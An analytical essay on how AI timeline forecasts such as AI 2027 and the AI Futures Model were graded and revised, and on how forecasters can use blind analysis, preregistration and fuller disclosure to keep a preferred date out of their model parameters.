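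He had reasons to be cautious about the company's own figures. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Other METR research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. The criticism concerned what the survey could show about risk, but most of it applies equally to estimates of uplift.

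### Grading the story

In August, Kokotajlo also used the many dated predictions in *AI 2027* as a check. He estimated how fast real events were moving compared with the story and delayed its remaining dates to match. At 75% of the story's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He considered this another interesting agreement and moved his median to one month earlier than the model's.

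The pace estimate came from grading that began in February. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the individual results were:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and reached only 74.5%.
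- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the story's companies got there.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the story's speed, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the website's graph.

The time-horizon result supports the model but counts against the published graph, whose curve showed progress 50% faster than what happened.

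The choice of average can move the forecast date by almost a year. Averaging by category put progress at 58% to 66% of the story's pace, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the story, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 58% of the story's pace, that would happen in spring 2028, and at 84%, in spring 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the slower figures, which made their story look worse and the date later.

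In a July note, the authors raised the 65% to about 75% as more data came in, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. By then they had removed some old predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. SWE-bench had been one of the worst results in February, so removing it would have raised the average. They also removed compute predictions that had mostly been on pace. They disclosed both changes, but a reader can't tell from the headline figures how much of the rise came from faster progress.

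The lowest grade was for how much AI was speeding up software research. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts noted that this uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted amount, and objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the story's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the story's prediction. The uplift grade is less of an outside check than it appears, because nobody had measured uplift. The grade was low mainly because the authors had lowered their own estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025.

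Other people's checks were broadly consistent. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly everything the story predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and called this "weeks, not months" behind. Five months of the story had taken six, which is 83% of the predicted pace. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it by a lot and AI experts somewhat. *AI 2027* had overestimated it, but by less than its critics expected.

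None of this shows that the authors set their parameters honestly. The story came from Kokotajlo's median in 2024, so a good grade mostly supports his intuition. A skilled forecaster could have written the same story and then tuned a model to it.

### November 2026: a number from inside Anthropic

Less than three months after the August update, METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, with access to internal data and about 15 employees. They used an internal index that combines many benchmark results into one score, and found that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

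METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace is 1, the excess over it is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Adding this to the old pace gives the 1.7x speedup from AI that Lifland and colleagues used. On the *AI 2027* trajectory, this speedup would have arrived in about April 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The authors had graded the speedup as far behind that trajectory in August, but it now appeared to be five months ahead.

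Both inputs to the 1.7x estimate, the overall acceleration and AI's share of it, are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. If the overall acceleration were 1.4x and AI's share stayed the same, the speedup from AI would be about 1.3x. If the overall acceleration were 1.9x but AI accounted for only half of it, the speedup would be 1.45x.

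Readers can check the 1.9x better than the 80%. METR published the curve behind the 1.9x, but Anthropic redacted most of the rest, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it couldn't discuss. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions included METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Outsiders who accept the 80% are therefore trusting METR's judgement, much as readers of a timeline model have to trust the people who built it.

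In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027. They reached this by comparing several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
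| Growth in uplift for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much research work it has automated | late 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration | some time in 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI multiplies their work | mid-2028 |

Filtering the full model's runs did not change its parameter ranges, but the remaining runs had different typical parameter values. The filtered runs gave a median of February 2027, and the authors' final forecast was less extreme. Their individual estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

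This filtering treats the 1.7x speedup as known, but in August even Kokotajlo's distribution gave a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. Suppose METR would report such a speedup 70% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who believed the August ranges should then raise the probability from 4% to about 23%, and conclude that METR had most likely overestimated. The authors instead accepted METR's figure, which makes sense only if they had stopped believing those ranges. They acknowledged this when they looked for reasons the model had been wrong, but the February 2027 date still comes from runs drawn from the same ranges.

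The 2027 forecast doesn't depend entirely on that date. The research-taste extrapolation assumes only that the recent pace continues, without further acceleration. That pace is the part of METR's report supported by a public curve. But the extrapolation also requires judgements about how good AI's research taste is now and how good it has to become.

As in August, several methods gave similar answers but shared sources, and nearly all of them rely on data from Anthropic. The latest date came from staff reports of uplift, the same sort of evidence the authors' favourite method had used three months earlier. Their main reason for discounting this date was that the method leaves out the effect of further automation, but they also acknowledged that employees may exaggerate, which would make the true date later still. A sceptic could fairly ask whether they would have kept uplift as their main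 method if it had given 2027 and the others 2028.

Cotra's reasoning suggests that the August uplift estimates were too low. Training compute accounts for some of the growth in AI capabilities, so doubling the overall pace requires software to improve two to three times as fast. Software progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the software speedup, or 4x to 9x. New ideas also get harder to find, which led her to guess a labour speedup of about 10x by now. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x.

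If we repeat Cotra's steps with 1.7x instead of a doubling, researchers would still have needed at least a 4x speedup. Kokotajlo's August numbers imply about 2.5x by early November, and only for coding, where AI helps most. Either his estimates were much too cautious or METR's figure is too high. Cotra works at METR, but she had not seen the unredacted report. She also thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post, so her agreement with them isn't independent confirmation.

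### Did the dates lead the models?

Kokotajlo says openly that he fits models to his intuitions, and the record mostly bears this out, so this part of the critics' description is hardly in dispute. Events and conversations explain the changes in his forecasts better than equations do, and in April he lowered a requirement because of an impression. The charge that he chose parameters to reach a date he wanted is much harder to support. He moved away from 2027 when it was embarrassing to do so, used cautious values for uplift in August, and preferred the less flattering average when grading his own scenario. 凤凰网 reports that when he shared the November forecast he wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger, which suggests he hadn't hoped for that result. But being convinced of a date can bias someone's choice of parameters even if they dread it.

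The AI Futures Project's published explanations can't settle whether its parameter choices were honest or motivated, because nearly every change to its forecasts went the same way as recent news. The dates moved later in 2025, when progress was slower than people expected, and earlier in 2026, when it was faster. An honest modeller would produce that pattern, and so would one who adjusted the parameters every few months to whatever felt right.

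The best evidence that the modelling did more than repeat what its creators already believed comes from two cases where the model and an intuition disagreed. In December 2025 Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder would come sooner than the new model implied, but he kept the model's median. Lifland had moved his forecast from 2033 to 2035 because of early results from the same model. However, both decisions were also in line with the pessimism of that autumn.

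Nobody outside the project can see how many runs came before the published ones. The website now keeps dated versions of each author's forecast, so a reader can compare August's with January's, but it doesn't show what an author tried and discarded in between, which was the information that distinguished Ines from Marek.

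## How can a forecaster keep the wanted date out of the parameters?

A forecaster who is convinced of a date can steer a model towards it while feeling fair, so resolving to be fair offers little protection. It is safer to choose the parameters without seeing the date they produce. Physicists developed ways to do this long before AI timeline models existed.

### Blind analysis in physics

In 1932 Frank Dunnington published a measurement of the ratio between the electron's charge and its mass. To calculate it he needed the angle between his electron source and his detector. He asked his machinist to make this angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and he avoided learning the true figure until he had finished everything else. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, treat this as an early blind analysis, which hides some part of the data or the result so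 that the analyst can't influence the outcome. Dunnington had warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value" by looking for corrections that move the result the right way.

Modern experiments do the hiding in software. The KTeV collaboration measured a slight difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. Two earlier experiments had disagreed, so the physicists might have drifted towards either. Their program therefore displayed a disguised result:

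displayed value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

A random number generator picked the sign and the constant C, and the team saw neither. Theorists' estimates of the true value ranged from a few ten-thousandths to about 15 ten-thousandths, while C was typically around 60 ten-thousandths, so the team could learn almost nothing about the true value from the displayed one. The physicists could still see how much each correction changed the result, but not in which direction, because the sign was hidden. They had to reveal the sign early to finish estimating their errors, but they removed C only a week before announcing the result.

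The evidence that physicists need such precautions is circumstantial. Klein and Roodman took more than 80 past measurements of four quantities, such as the lifetime of the neutron, and compared each with the average that physicists accepted at the time and with the modern value. Their measure of disagreement should be about 83 if the stated errors are right. It was 131 around the old averages and 250 around the modern values, so the measurements agreed better with the averages accepted at the time. But experiments that share a flawed technique would show the same pattern even if no physicist was biased.

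In 2015 the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to adopt blind analysis (Stanford News, 2015). Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* argues for using it in psychology, where one person can scramble the data and another can settle on an analysis before seeing the real outcome.

A timeline program could also use a hidden offset, adding a secret number of months to every date it displayed. Marek, the hypothetical forecaster who went looking for a survey after his first run gave October 2029, might have seen March 2035 instead. He couldn't have known that his true date was 14 months later than he wanted. A hidden sign wouldn't help, because everyone knows that a longer doubling time delays the milestone, and one trial run would reveal the reversal. The offset wouldn't help with the three-number uplift formula either, since Marek could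 calculate the date by hand. For small models, disguising the questions makes more sense.

### Lifland's blind estimates

In 2025, Lifland estimated d, the factor that sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before, by comparing task difficulties without knowing what his answers implied for the curve. A lower d gives a steeper curve. He compared the difficulty of going from one-hour to four-hour tasks with that of going from one-week to four-week tasks, then compared the one-week to four-week step with the step from one year to four years. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that the first comparison implied a d of about 0.93 and the second about 0.7.

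If a working week has 40 hours and a working year has 2,000, those values have the following consequences:

| Comparison | Blind estimate of d | Progress the later step needs, relative to the earlier one | The same with d at 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to weeks | 0.93 | 68% | 64% |
| Weeks to years | 0.7 | 13% | 62% |

No single d matches both answers. Lifland's coding experience suggested that a four-month project needs much more planning and fixing of mistakes than a one-month project, but that the difference between a four-hour task and a one-hour task is smaller. He therefore expected most of the steepening at horizons of weeks or months. The group's curve steepens at the same rate throughout, which made it too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

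The group tried other functions but found no comparably simple one that fitted his intuitions better. It kept the curve and set d to 0.92, because 0.7 matched the past poorly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends.

This choice made the forecast later. Suppose the horizon is one hour, the next doubling takes 5.5 months, the Automated Coder needs a horizon of three years, and there is no speedup from AI research. The wait is about 45 months if d is 0.92 throughout, and about 37 months if d is 0.93 up to one week and 0.7 after that.

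Overriding a blind estimate can be justified, because blinding protects against one kind of bias but doesn't make the estimate correct. Klein and Roodman write that nobody should publish a result they know to be wrong just because they obtained it blindly, and recommend that physicists say which changes they made after unblinding. The AI Futures Project did much the same by publishing the blind estimates, the value it used instead and its reasons.

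The reasons deserve different amounts of trust. A poor match with past time horizons would count against 0.7 whatever date it gave. A comparison with other trends is riskier, because a forecaster who rejects a value for disagreeing with other extrapolations may be rejecting it for its date. Lifland's own forecast for the Automated Coder was already later than the model's output, and a steeper curve would have widened the gap. That isn't evidence that he chose 0.92 for its date, and the value is close to one of his blind estimates. But a forecaster who wanted to use blind estimates more strictly would decide beforehand which findings could overrule them.

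### Committing in advance

Medical researchers make such commitments in public registries, where they name the outcome they will use to judge a treatment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered in advance, and 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered in advance, and only 2 reported a significant benefit.

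Twelve of those 25 did show a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose the measure afterwards, they could have announced a success in almost half the trials. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop, because other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, which left less for a new treatment to add.

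Results from psychology are more mixed. *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered studies with similar studies that weren't preregistered. The two groups had about as many positive results and similar effect sizes, though the preregistered studies had bigger samples. Registered reports go further, because the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone has results. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes how 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers. They rated the registered reports as much more rigorous and no less creative. Registered reports also tend to contain fewer positive findings.

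None of this helps if researchers don't register. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the share of published trials with any registration rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

Registration works less well for a timeline model than for a drug trial. A trial takes years, so a researcher who registers at the start can't know the result. A timeline model returns a date in seconds, so a forecaster can run it privately, adjust the parameters and then register them. Registered parameters are convincing mainly when somebody else holds the code, or when the forecaster commits to them before anyone has finished the equations.

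Forecasters can avoid the problem by registering how they will respond to future evidence, since they can't see that evidence yet. Before Claude Opus 4.6 led him to lower the time horizon he required for an Automated Coder, Kokotajlo could have written down what a new AI system would have to do to justify lowering it, and by how much. He would also have had to say what would make him raise the requirement, which people rarely consider after good news.

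Some forecasters already register short-term predictions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, analyses a survey that asked people to forecast a year of AI progress. Forecasters in such a survey could also state, for each prediction, which of their model's parameters they would change if the prediction failed, and by how much.

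### Letting other people choose

A forecaster can also take parameters from people with no stake in the date. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research group Forethought, models how fast AI software would improve after AI had automated AI research. Forethought put the initial speedup at between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It based this estimate on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific gains and a simple economic model. Outside opinion helped, but the modellers still had to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers, and a range this wide leaves a forecaster plenty of room to choose a preferred value.

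Kwa set the parameters of his smaller model partly by "asking around", and recorded one disagreement in the METR note. He thought each step in automation needs at least 4.5 times as much effective compute as the one before, while his colleague David Rein's lower limit works out at about 8.2. In the simplified calculation that gave September 2028 as the earliest date, Rein's figure gives October 2029. Because Kwa recorded the disagreement, readers can see that one colleague's opinion about one parameter moves that date by 13 months.

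It also matters how independent the other people are of the forecaster. The AI Futures Project checked its corrected speedup curve against estimates from six people, of whom three had helped write its forecasts and three were research trainees working with the group. People who talk to each other every week probably share biases as well as information.

Outside measurements are better than outside opinions, but forecasters still decide how to use them. In the summer of 2026, an evaluation by P-Zero Research suggested that AI's research taste was improving faster than the AI Futures Project had thought. Lifland raised his estimate of the rate from 2.1 to 2.3, and Halstead chose 2.69 partly because of the same research. Kokotajlo kept his at 3, on the grounds that it was already higher than theirs. He may be right, but if the evidence supports a rate of about 2.3 to 2.7, it gives him as much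 reason to lower his estimate as it gave Lifland to raise his. The update includes no figure from the evaluation that would settle this.

Physicists have a stricter way of dividing the work. To measure the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, one team at Brookhaven measured a frequency and another measured the magnetic field. The answer required both measurements, and each team kept a secret offset in its own results until both had finished. Three people could fill in the uplift formula in the same way, with one estimating present uplift, another the doubling time and the third the uplift at the Automated Coder. Each would know which way their number moved the date, but not what value would produce 2028.

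A forecaster can also divide the work with opponents. *How scientists fool themselves* includes collaboration with academic rivals among the strategies researchers are trying against bias. The AI Futures Project has made limited use of its critics. It advertised a bounty for criticism of the April 2025 model and paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each. The critics found real mistakes, but only after thousands of people had seen the forecast.

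If Lifland and titotal had collaborated earlier, they could have agreed on a set of questions comparing task lengths, answered them separately and run the model with each set of answers. They would probably still have disagreed about superexponential growth. The two resulting dates would have shown how much that disagreement mattered, and neither could have chosen the questions to suit themselves.

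Klein and Roodman think that independent analyses are good at catching errors but that blinding prevents bias more directly. The two methods combine well, because analysts with different hidden offsets can't compare answers and adjust them to agree. Kokotajlo lengthened his doubling time partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. If he had recorded his own figure first, readers could have separated his view from theirs.

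### Can forecasters be blind to a model they built?

Hiding the result from an experienced forecaster seems pointless, because they can guess it. They know that higher present uplift brings the date forward and that a longer doubling time pushes it back. Lifland certainly knew that calling long tasks easier would make his curve steeper.

However, physicists often hide only part of what they know. In the 1980s a group at Irvine tested Newton's law of gravity by measuring the pull of small weights. The physicists knew the mass of one weight only to within 1%, and someone outside the group kept the exact figure. This told them roughly what result to expect, but they were looking for deviations as small as one part in 10,000, so they didn't know enough to steer the result. They hid the exact mass partly to avoid a "slackening of analysis effort" once the answer looked right.

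For a timeline model, too, hiding the size of each parameter's effect on the date from the forecaster is often enough. A forecaster who knows only the direction of each effect can shade every number a little towards an early date, but can't adjust them to land on a particular year. In a large model, even the authors may not know the sizes. In a discussion of how far the parameter d could move the date, one of the AI Futures Model's authors knew what setting d to 1 did with their own parameters, but not what was happening with Lifland's.

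The objection is much stronger against a small model. Anyone who has used the uplift formula for an afternoon knows that halving the excess over 1x adds one doubling time to the wait. At 5 months per doubling, they know that choosing 1.5x instead of 2x makes the date 5 months later. Disguised questions help a little. Whoever asks them can also mix in comparisons the model doesn't use, much as some physicists add fake events to their data and remove them at the end. Otherwise, the forecaster should take the numbers from other people or admit that the estimate wasn't blind.

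### Looking at the output finds mistakes

The April 2025 model is the best argument against too much blinding, because a backcast before publication would have exposed the bug in its speedup curve.

A physicist told Klein and Roodman about a similar experience in a search for a rare decay of the pion. An earlier experiment had suggested that the decay happened less than about once in a million times, so the physicist's group concentrated on removing background noise. Then they heard that another laboratory had seen it at around one in ten thousand. The signal was plainly visible in their own apparatus, and they could have found it on the first day. To avoid this problem, Klein and Roodman propose exploring part of the data openly and keeping the rest hidden.

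Checking the forecast date is a poor way to find mistakes. On the *AI 2027* website's curve, each doubling of the time horizon was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, but a bug made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier instead. Lifland had chosen 15% because it made the curve reach a superhuman coder at about the intended time, so checking only the end of the curve would not have revealed the bug. The group found it long after titotal's critique.

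A forecaster can hide the milestone date and still check nearly everything else. The program can display past time horizons and past speedups, which is all a backcast needs. It can also run on made-up inputs whose right answer the forecaster already knows. Either check could have caught the April model's speedup bug without anyone seeing a forecast. To explore the whole model, forecasters can use another person's published parameters before choosing their own, although they will learn what each parameter does.

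### An order of work

These methods fit together in the following order, which works for a single forecaster with a spreadsheet as well as for a group:

1. Write down a range for every parameter, with the source and the reason, and say which parameters should be high together. Disguise the questions or ask other people where possible. Save everything with a timestamp before the model has returned any date.
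2. List the checks to carry out, and say what would count as a failure and which results could overrule an estimate.
3. Test the code on made-up inputs and on the past with the date hidden, and fix what fails.
4. Reveal the date and save that first output, however odd it looks.
5. Inspect the results and finish the whole list of checks, even if the date seems right.
6. Log every later change with the old value, the new value, what prompted it, the reason and the effect on the date.

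Changes after the fourth step are legitimate, and a forecaster who finds a real bug should fix it. But by then the forecaster knows the date, so the reason for each change has to be good enough to persuade someone who would have preferred the opposite result. Without such a reason, the forecaster can leave the parameter alone and correct the output instead.

The effect of one change on the date can depend on the other changes made with it. The AI Futures Project's list of changes for April 2026 gave reasons for the main ones but only a combined effect on each forecaster's date. Cutting Kokotajlo's required horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. Assuming steady doubling, that moves the date 8.7 months earlier at his old doubling time of 5.5 months, but 6.3 months earlier at his new one of 4 months. A forecaster should therefore record the effect of each change by itself,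 starting from the old settings, and also its effect when the changes are applied in the order they were made. The effects recorded in order add up to the total, while the separate effects prevent anyone from making a change look small by applying it last.

Forecasters don't always have time for the whole procedure. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 forecast quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. A forecaster in that position may have to postpone some of the checks. Saving the estimates before the first run takes only a few minutes, and it is the only step that can't be done later.

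## What should a published timeline model disclose?

If Ines kept her log private, her readers would see the same three numbers as Marek's and have no reason to trust hers more. A careful forecaster still has to decide how much of her work to show.

In a guide to what Open Philanthropy calls "reasoning transparency", Muehlhauser (2017) argued that the reader of an analysis wants to know, "How should I update my view in response to this?" For a timeline model, the answer depends on how much of the date came from evidence and how much from the forecaster's belief. The most useful disclosures help readers tell these apart.

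### Measured, fitted or judged

Readers may suspect a forecaster of passing off guesses as data, which the forecaster can address by labelling every parameter as measured, fitted to data or judged. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) came fairly close to this. Its write-up of the April 2025 model included a table with a range and a reason for most parameters.

The parameters came from very different sources. The starting time horizon of 15 minutes was METR's measurement of a single AI system. The doubling time of 4.5 months was a judgment based on trends of 7, 3.5 and 2.5 months from different tests and periods. The 4 months allowed for making AI cheap and fast enough came from an earlier estimate of 6.9 months, cut by roughly half based on an eyeballed reading of one of METR's graphs. The table explained why growth might be superexponential but gave no reason for assuming that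 each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, even though that 10% turned out to be one of the numbers that mattered most.

"Judged" can mean many things, so a forecaster should also say what the judgement is based on. Muehlhauser listed 18 kinds of support that a claim might have, from careful study of the research to a general intuition about how the world works. After guessing what some sleep research would cost, he wrote that the figures were "just pulled from vague memories of conversations" and could be wrong by a factor of ten. A sentence like that takes a minute to write, and it stops readers from relying on the number more than its author does.

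A published model should also state which uncertainties its ranges include. Lifland and Jurkovic's graph of RE-Bench scores had an 80% band around the date when AI would match the best human. They explained that the band reflected only their uncertainty about the highest possible score and was "not meant to represent an epistemic state". Anyone who missed that explanation would have thought they were far more confident than they were.

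### The date before the model

Forecasters can most easily answer the suspicion that they started from a date by saying which date they started from. Muehlhauser did something similar when he estimated how likely various animals were to be conscious. He told readers that he had first chosen the probabilities by intuition, then thought about what seemed to be influencing him, and only then filled in his report's table comparing the animals on four factors. Without that explanation, readers could easily have assumed that he calculated the probabilities from the table.

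He also told readers which theories of consciousness he had held before he began. He ended up more convinced of them, and wrote that this might be because the arguments were good or because he was as prone to confirmation bias as nearly everyone else. A forecaster could similarly write, "I expected 2028 before I built this, and the model returned 2028." Readers would then know not to count the belief and the model as two separate reasons to expect 2028.

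The forecaster should also disclose whether they saw any output before settling the parameters, as in the August 2026 footnote. A log of later changes lets readers check whether the forecaster kept adjusting the model until they liked the result.

The *AI 2027* forecast documents some of its revisions well. Lifland and Jurkovic dated many of their corrections in the text, including one four days after publication that changed the late end of a range from 2050 to after 2050. When Lifland revised the model in May 2025, his medians for the two methods moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030, and the results table now shows both the old and new figures. However, he posted that revision without announcing it, and apologised after titotal came across it.

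Small changes can also go unexplained. In the August 2026 update, AI Futures Project assessed a prediction about how far Chinese AI was behind the leading American company. The version on its blog gives a gap of about 7 months. In their copy on a discussion forum, Lifland and colleagues put the gap at about 4 months and argue that the true gap is probably larger. Neither figure has a correction note beside it. The discrepancy doesn't affect the date of the Automated Coder, but a reader who compared the copies would have to guess which figure came first and why it changed.

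A useful log gives the reason for each change and the size of its effect. In August the group explained that an approximation in its old code would have made the Automated Coder arrive too early, but it didn't say by how much. It did better with another change, which made the model allow for the time needed to train a new AI system after improving its software. It published charts showing the effect of that change with Kokotajlo's parameters and with Lifland's.

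### Which assumptions decide the date?

A forecaster can disclose every assumption and still leave readers unaware of the most important one. Peter Johnson, the other critic who received a bounty, complained that readers of the April 2025 model would find its superexponential curve only in a table and an expandable box, even though the curve could take the time horizon to infinity within a few years. He thought that this curve and the speedup from AI research together determined the result almost regardless of the other parameters. In his view, a forecaster who wasn't already committed to a date would have tested this and made sure every reader knew.

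Lifland replied that he had not tried to hide the curve and that it perhaps belonged in the summary. He also thought that a more rigorous write-up would have taken much longer and reached a similar conclusion about whether 2027 was plausible. That may be a fair reason for not doing everything Johnson wanted, but it is a weak reason for skipping this one test. Changing d from 0.90 to 0.95 and rerunning the model takes minutes, and would have shown that Lifland's date moves by more than a year.

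Andrea Saltelli and colleagues (2013), in *What do I make of your latinorum?*, proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. Ordinary sensitivity analysis varies a model's inputs to see how much the output changes. An auditor also looks for assumptions that the modellers never varied, asks who wanted the model and why, and checks whether anyone has understated or overstated the uncertainty. One of their rules is that modellers should find their sensitive assumptions before somebody else does. The AI Futures Project could have followed this rule in December 2025 by stating at the top of its announcement that one parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Readers of METR's research note learned this from Kwa instead.

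Modellers can also mislead with a sensitivity test that is accurate but too narrow. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that the assumed ceiling on RE-Bench scores hardly affected their forecast, since changing it by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year. titotal's refit without an assumed ceiling gave a completely different result. There were good reasons to reject the refit, but the original claim was too broad. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added the words "within this range".

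Changing one parameter at a time also fails to test combinations in which several parameters are unusual at once. *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) illustrates this with geometry. If every parameter is rescaled so that its range has length 1, the possible combinations fill a cube with one dimension for each parameter. A modeller who changes one parameter at a time from the centre never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube. That ball fills 52% of the cube with three parameters, as in the uplift formula, 1.6% with Kwa's 8, and less than a thousand-trillionth with the 33 in the AI Futures Model. With many parameters, almost all the combinations are in the corners, outside the ball.

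The project's Monte Carlo simulations include combinations like these, but a reader who moves only one slider on the website won't see them. Because the effect of one parameter depends on the others, a forecaster should publish results for each important parameter alone and for a few pairs of them.

### Whose date, and a date for what?

When newspapers misreported the AI Futures Project's forecasts in January 2026, most of the information they needed was already public. The group distinguishes three ways of reducing a forecast to one date: the mode (the most likely year), the median, and the date the model returns with every parameter at its median.

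The mode usually comes before the median, because a milestone can be decades late but only a little early. Kokotajlo's distribution from August 2026 is an example. Lifland and colleagues give his 10th percentile as January 2027, his median as November 2027 and his 90th percentile as April 2030. Counted from mid-August 2026, those are waits of about 5, 15 and 44 months, each roughly three times the one before. A lognormal distribution, a common shape with a long tail of late dates, fits them well. For this shape:

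most likely wait = median wait × e^(−σ²)

σ measures the spread and is about 0.86 when the percentiles are a factor of three apart. The most likely wait is therefore 15 × 0.48, or about 7 months, which puts the most likely date in March 2027. A journalist who compared that date with the same forecast's median would report an eight-month delay, even though Kokotajlo hadn't changed his forecast.

The newspapers made a mistake of this kind when they compared 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, with newer figures of other types. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". His median for AGI had moved from 2028 at publication to December 2030, so readers got the right direction but could not tell how far he had moved.

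The group had tried to prevent this. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* that November explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. But the note, the website's label about Lifland's parameters and the numbers that journalists wanted were in three different places. The group admitted that the comparison was "tricky", since it had not prominently reported its new modes or its old medians. A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by labelling every published date with the name, the milestone and the type of figure, and printing the previous figure of the same type next to it.

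Reporting the model's output separately from the final forecast also addresses the suspicion that the authors don't believe their own model and hope nobody notices. The April 2025 results table has separate rows for each method's output and each forecaster's all-things-considered date. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives a median of January 2032 from the model and November 2033 all things considered. FutureSearch wrote that it had not published the November 2033 date on the *AI 2027* site, but the table there now lists 2033.

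Lifland went further in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the December model. He linked to a list of all the adjustments he considered and gave figures from before and after those he made. For example, he raised the chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated hardware research and production. Readers who see the rejected adjustments can judge whether he accepted only those that favored his prior view.

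Forecasters also need to say exactly what they are forecasting. The same post cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition of AGI. The project's own supplementary materials implied that its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. In August 2026, the project admitted that it hadn't thought much about this and that some of its authors had been assuming the opposite. Any earlier disagreement between the authors could therefore have come partly from answering different questions. They now all forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

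### Code, errors and interests

titotal could compare the April 2025 model with its description only because the group had published the code. Without it, readers have to trust that the program does what the authors think it does, and in this case it didn't. But published code helps only if somebody reads it, which takes far longer than reading the write-up. Authors can make checking easier by including a worked example and having the program reproduce it automatically. The group's correction of the speedup bug contained one, and the original code would have failed it.

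The AI Futures Project showed critics that it wanted to hear about errors by offering $500 bounties, and it promised thousands of dollars more in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. But $500 is not much for rebuilding a simulation, and an unclaimed bounty is poor evidence that a model is correct unless people have actually looked for errors. Forecasters could base the payment on how many months a mistake moves the date, with the same rate in both directions. Critics would then have as much reason to look for errors that make the date too early as for those that make it too late, a balance that forecasters' own incentives don't always have.

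Finally, readers may suspect that the forecaster benefits from predicting a particular date. Muehlhauser includes the author's biases and conflicts of interest among the things a reader wants to know. For a timeline model, the relevant interests include the forecaster's funders, employers, investments, bets and any date the forecaster has publicly defended.

Interests like these can be hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project's list of past forecasts includes a February 2024 statement by Kokotajlo that he expects to need some money within about three years, because he thinks AGI will be as likely as not by then. Someone who plans their finances around a forecast probably believes it, but may also find it harder to give up. Forecasters should therefore disclose such plans, even though the plans suggest sincerity.

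### Would readers stop listening?

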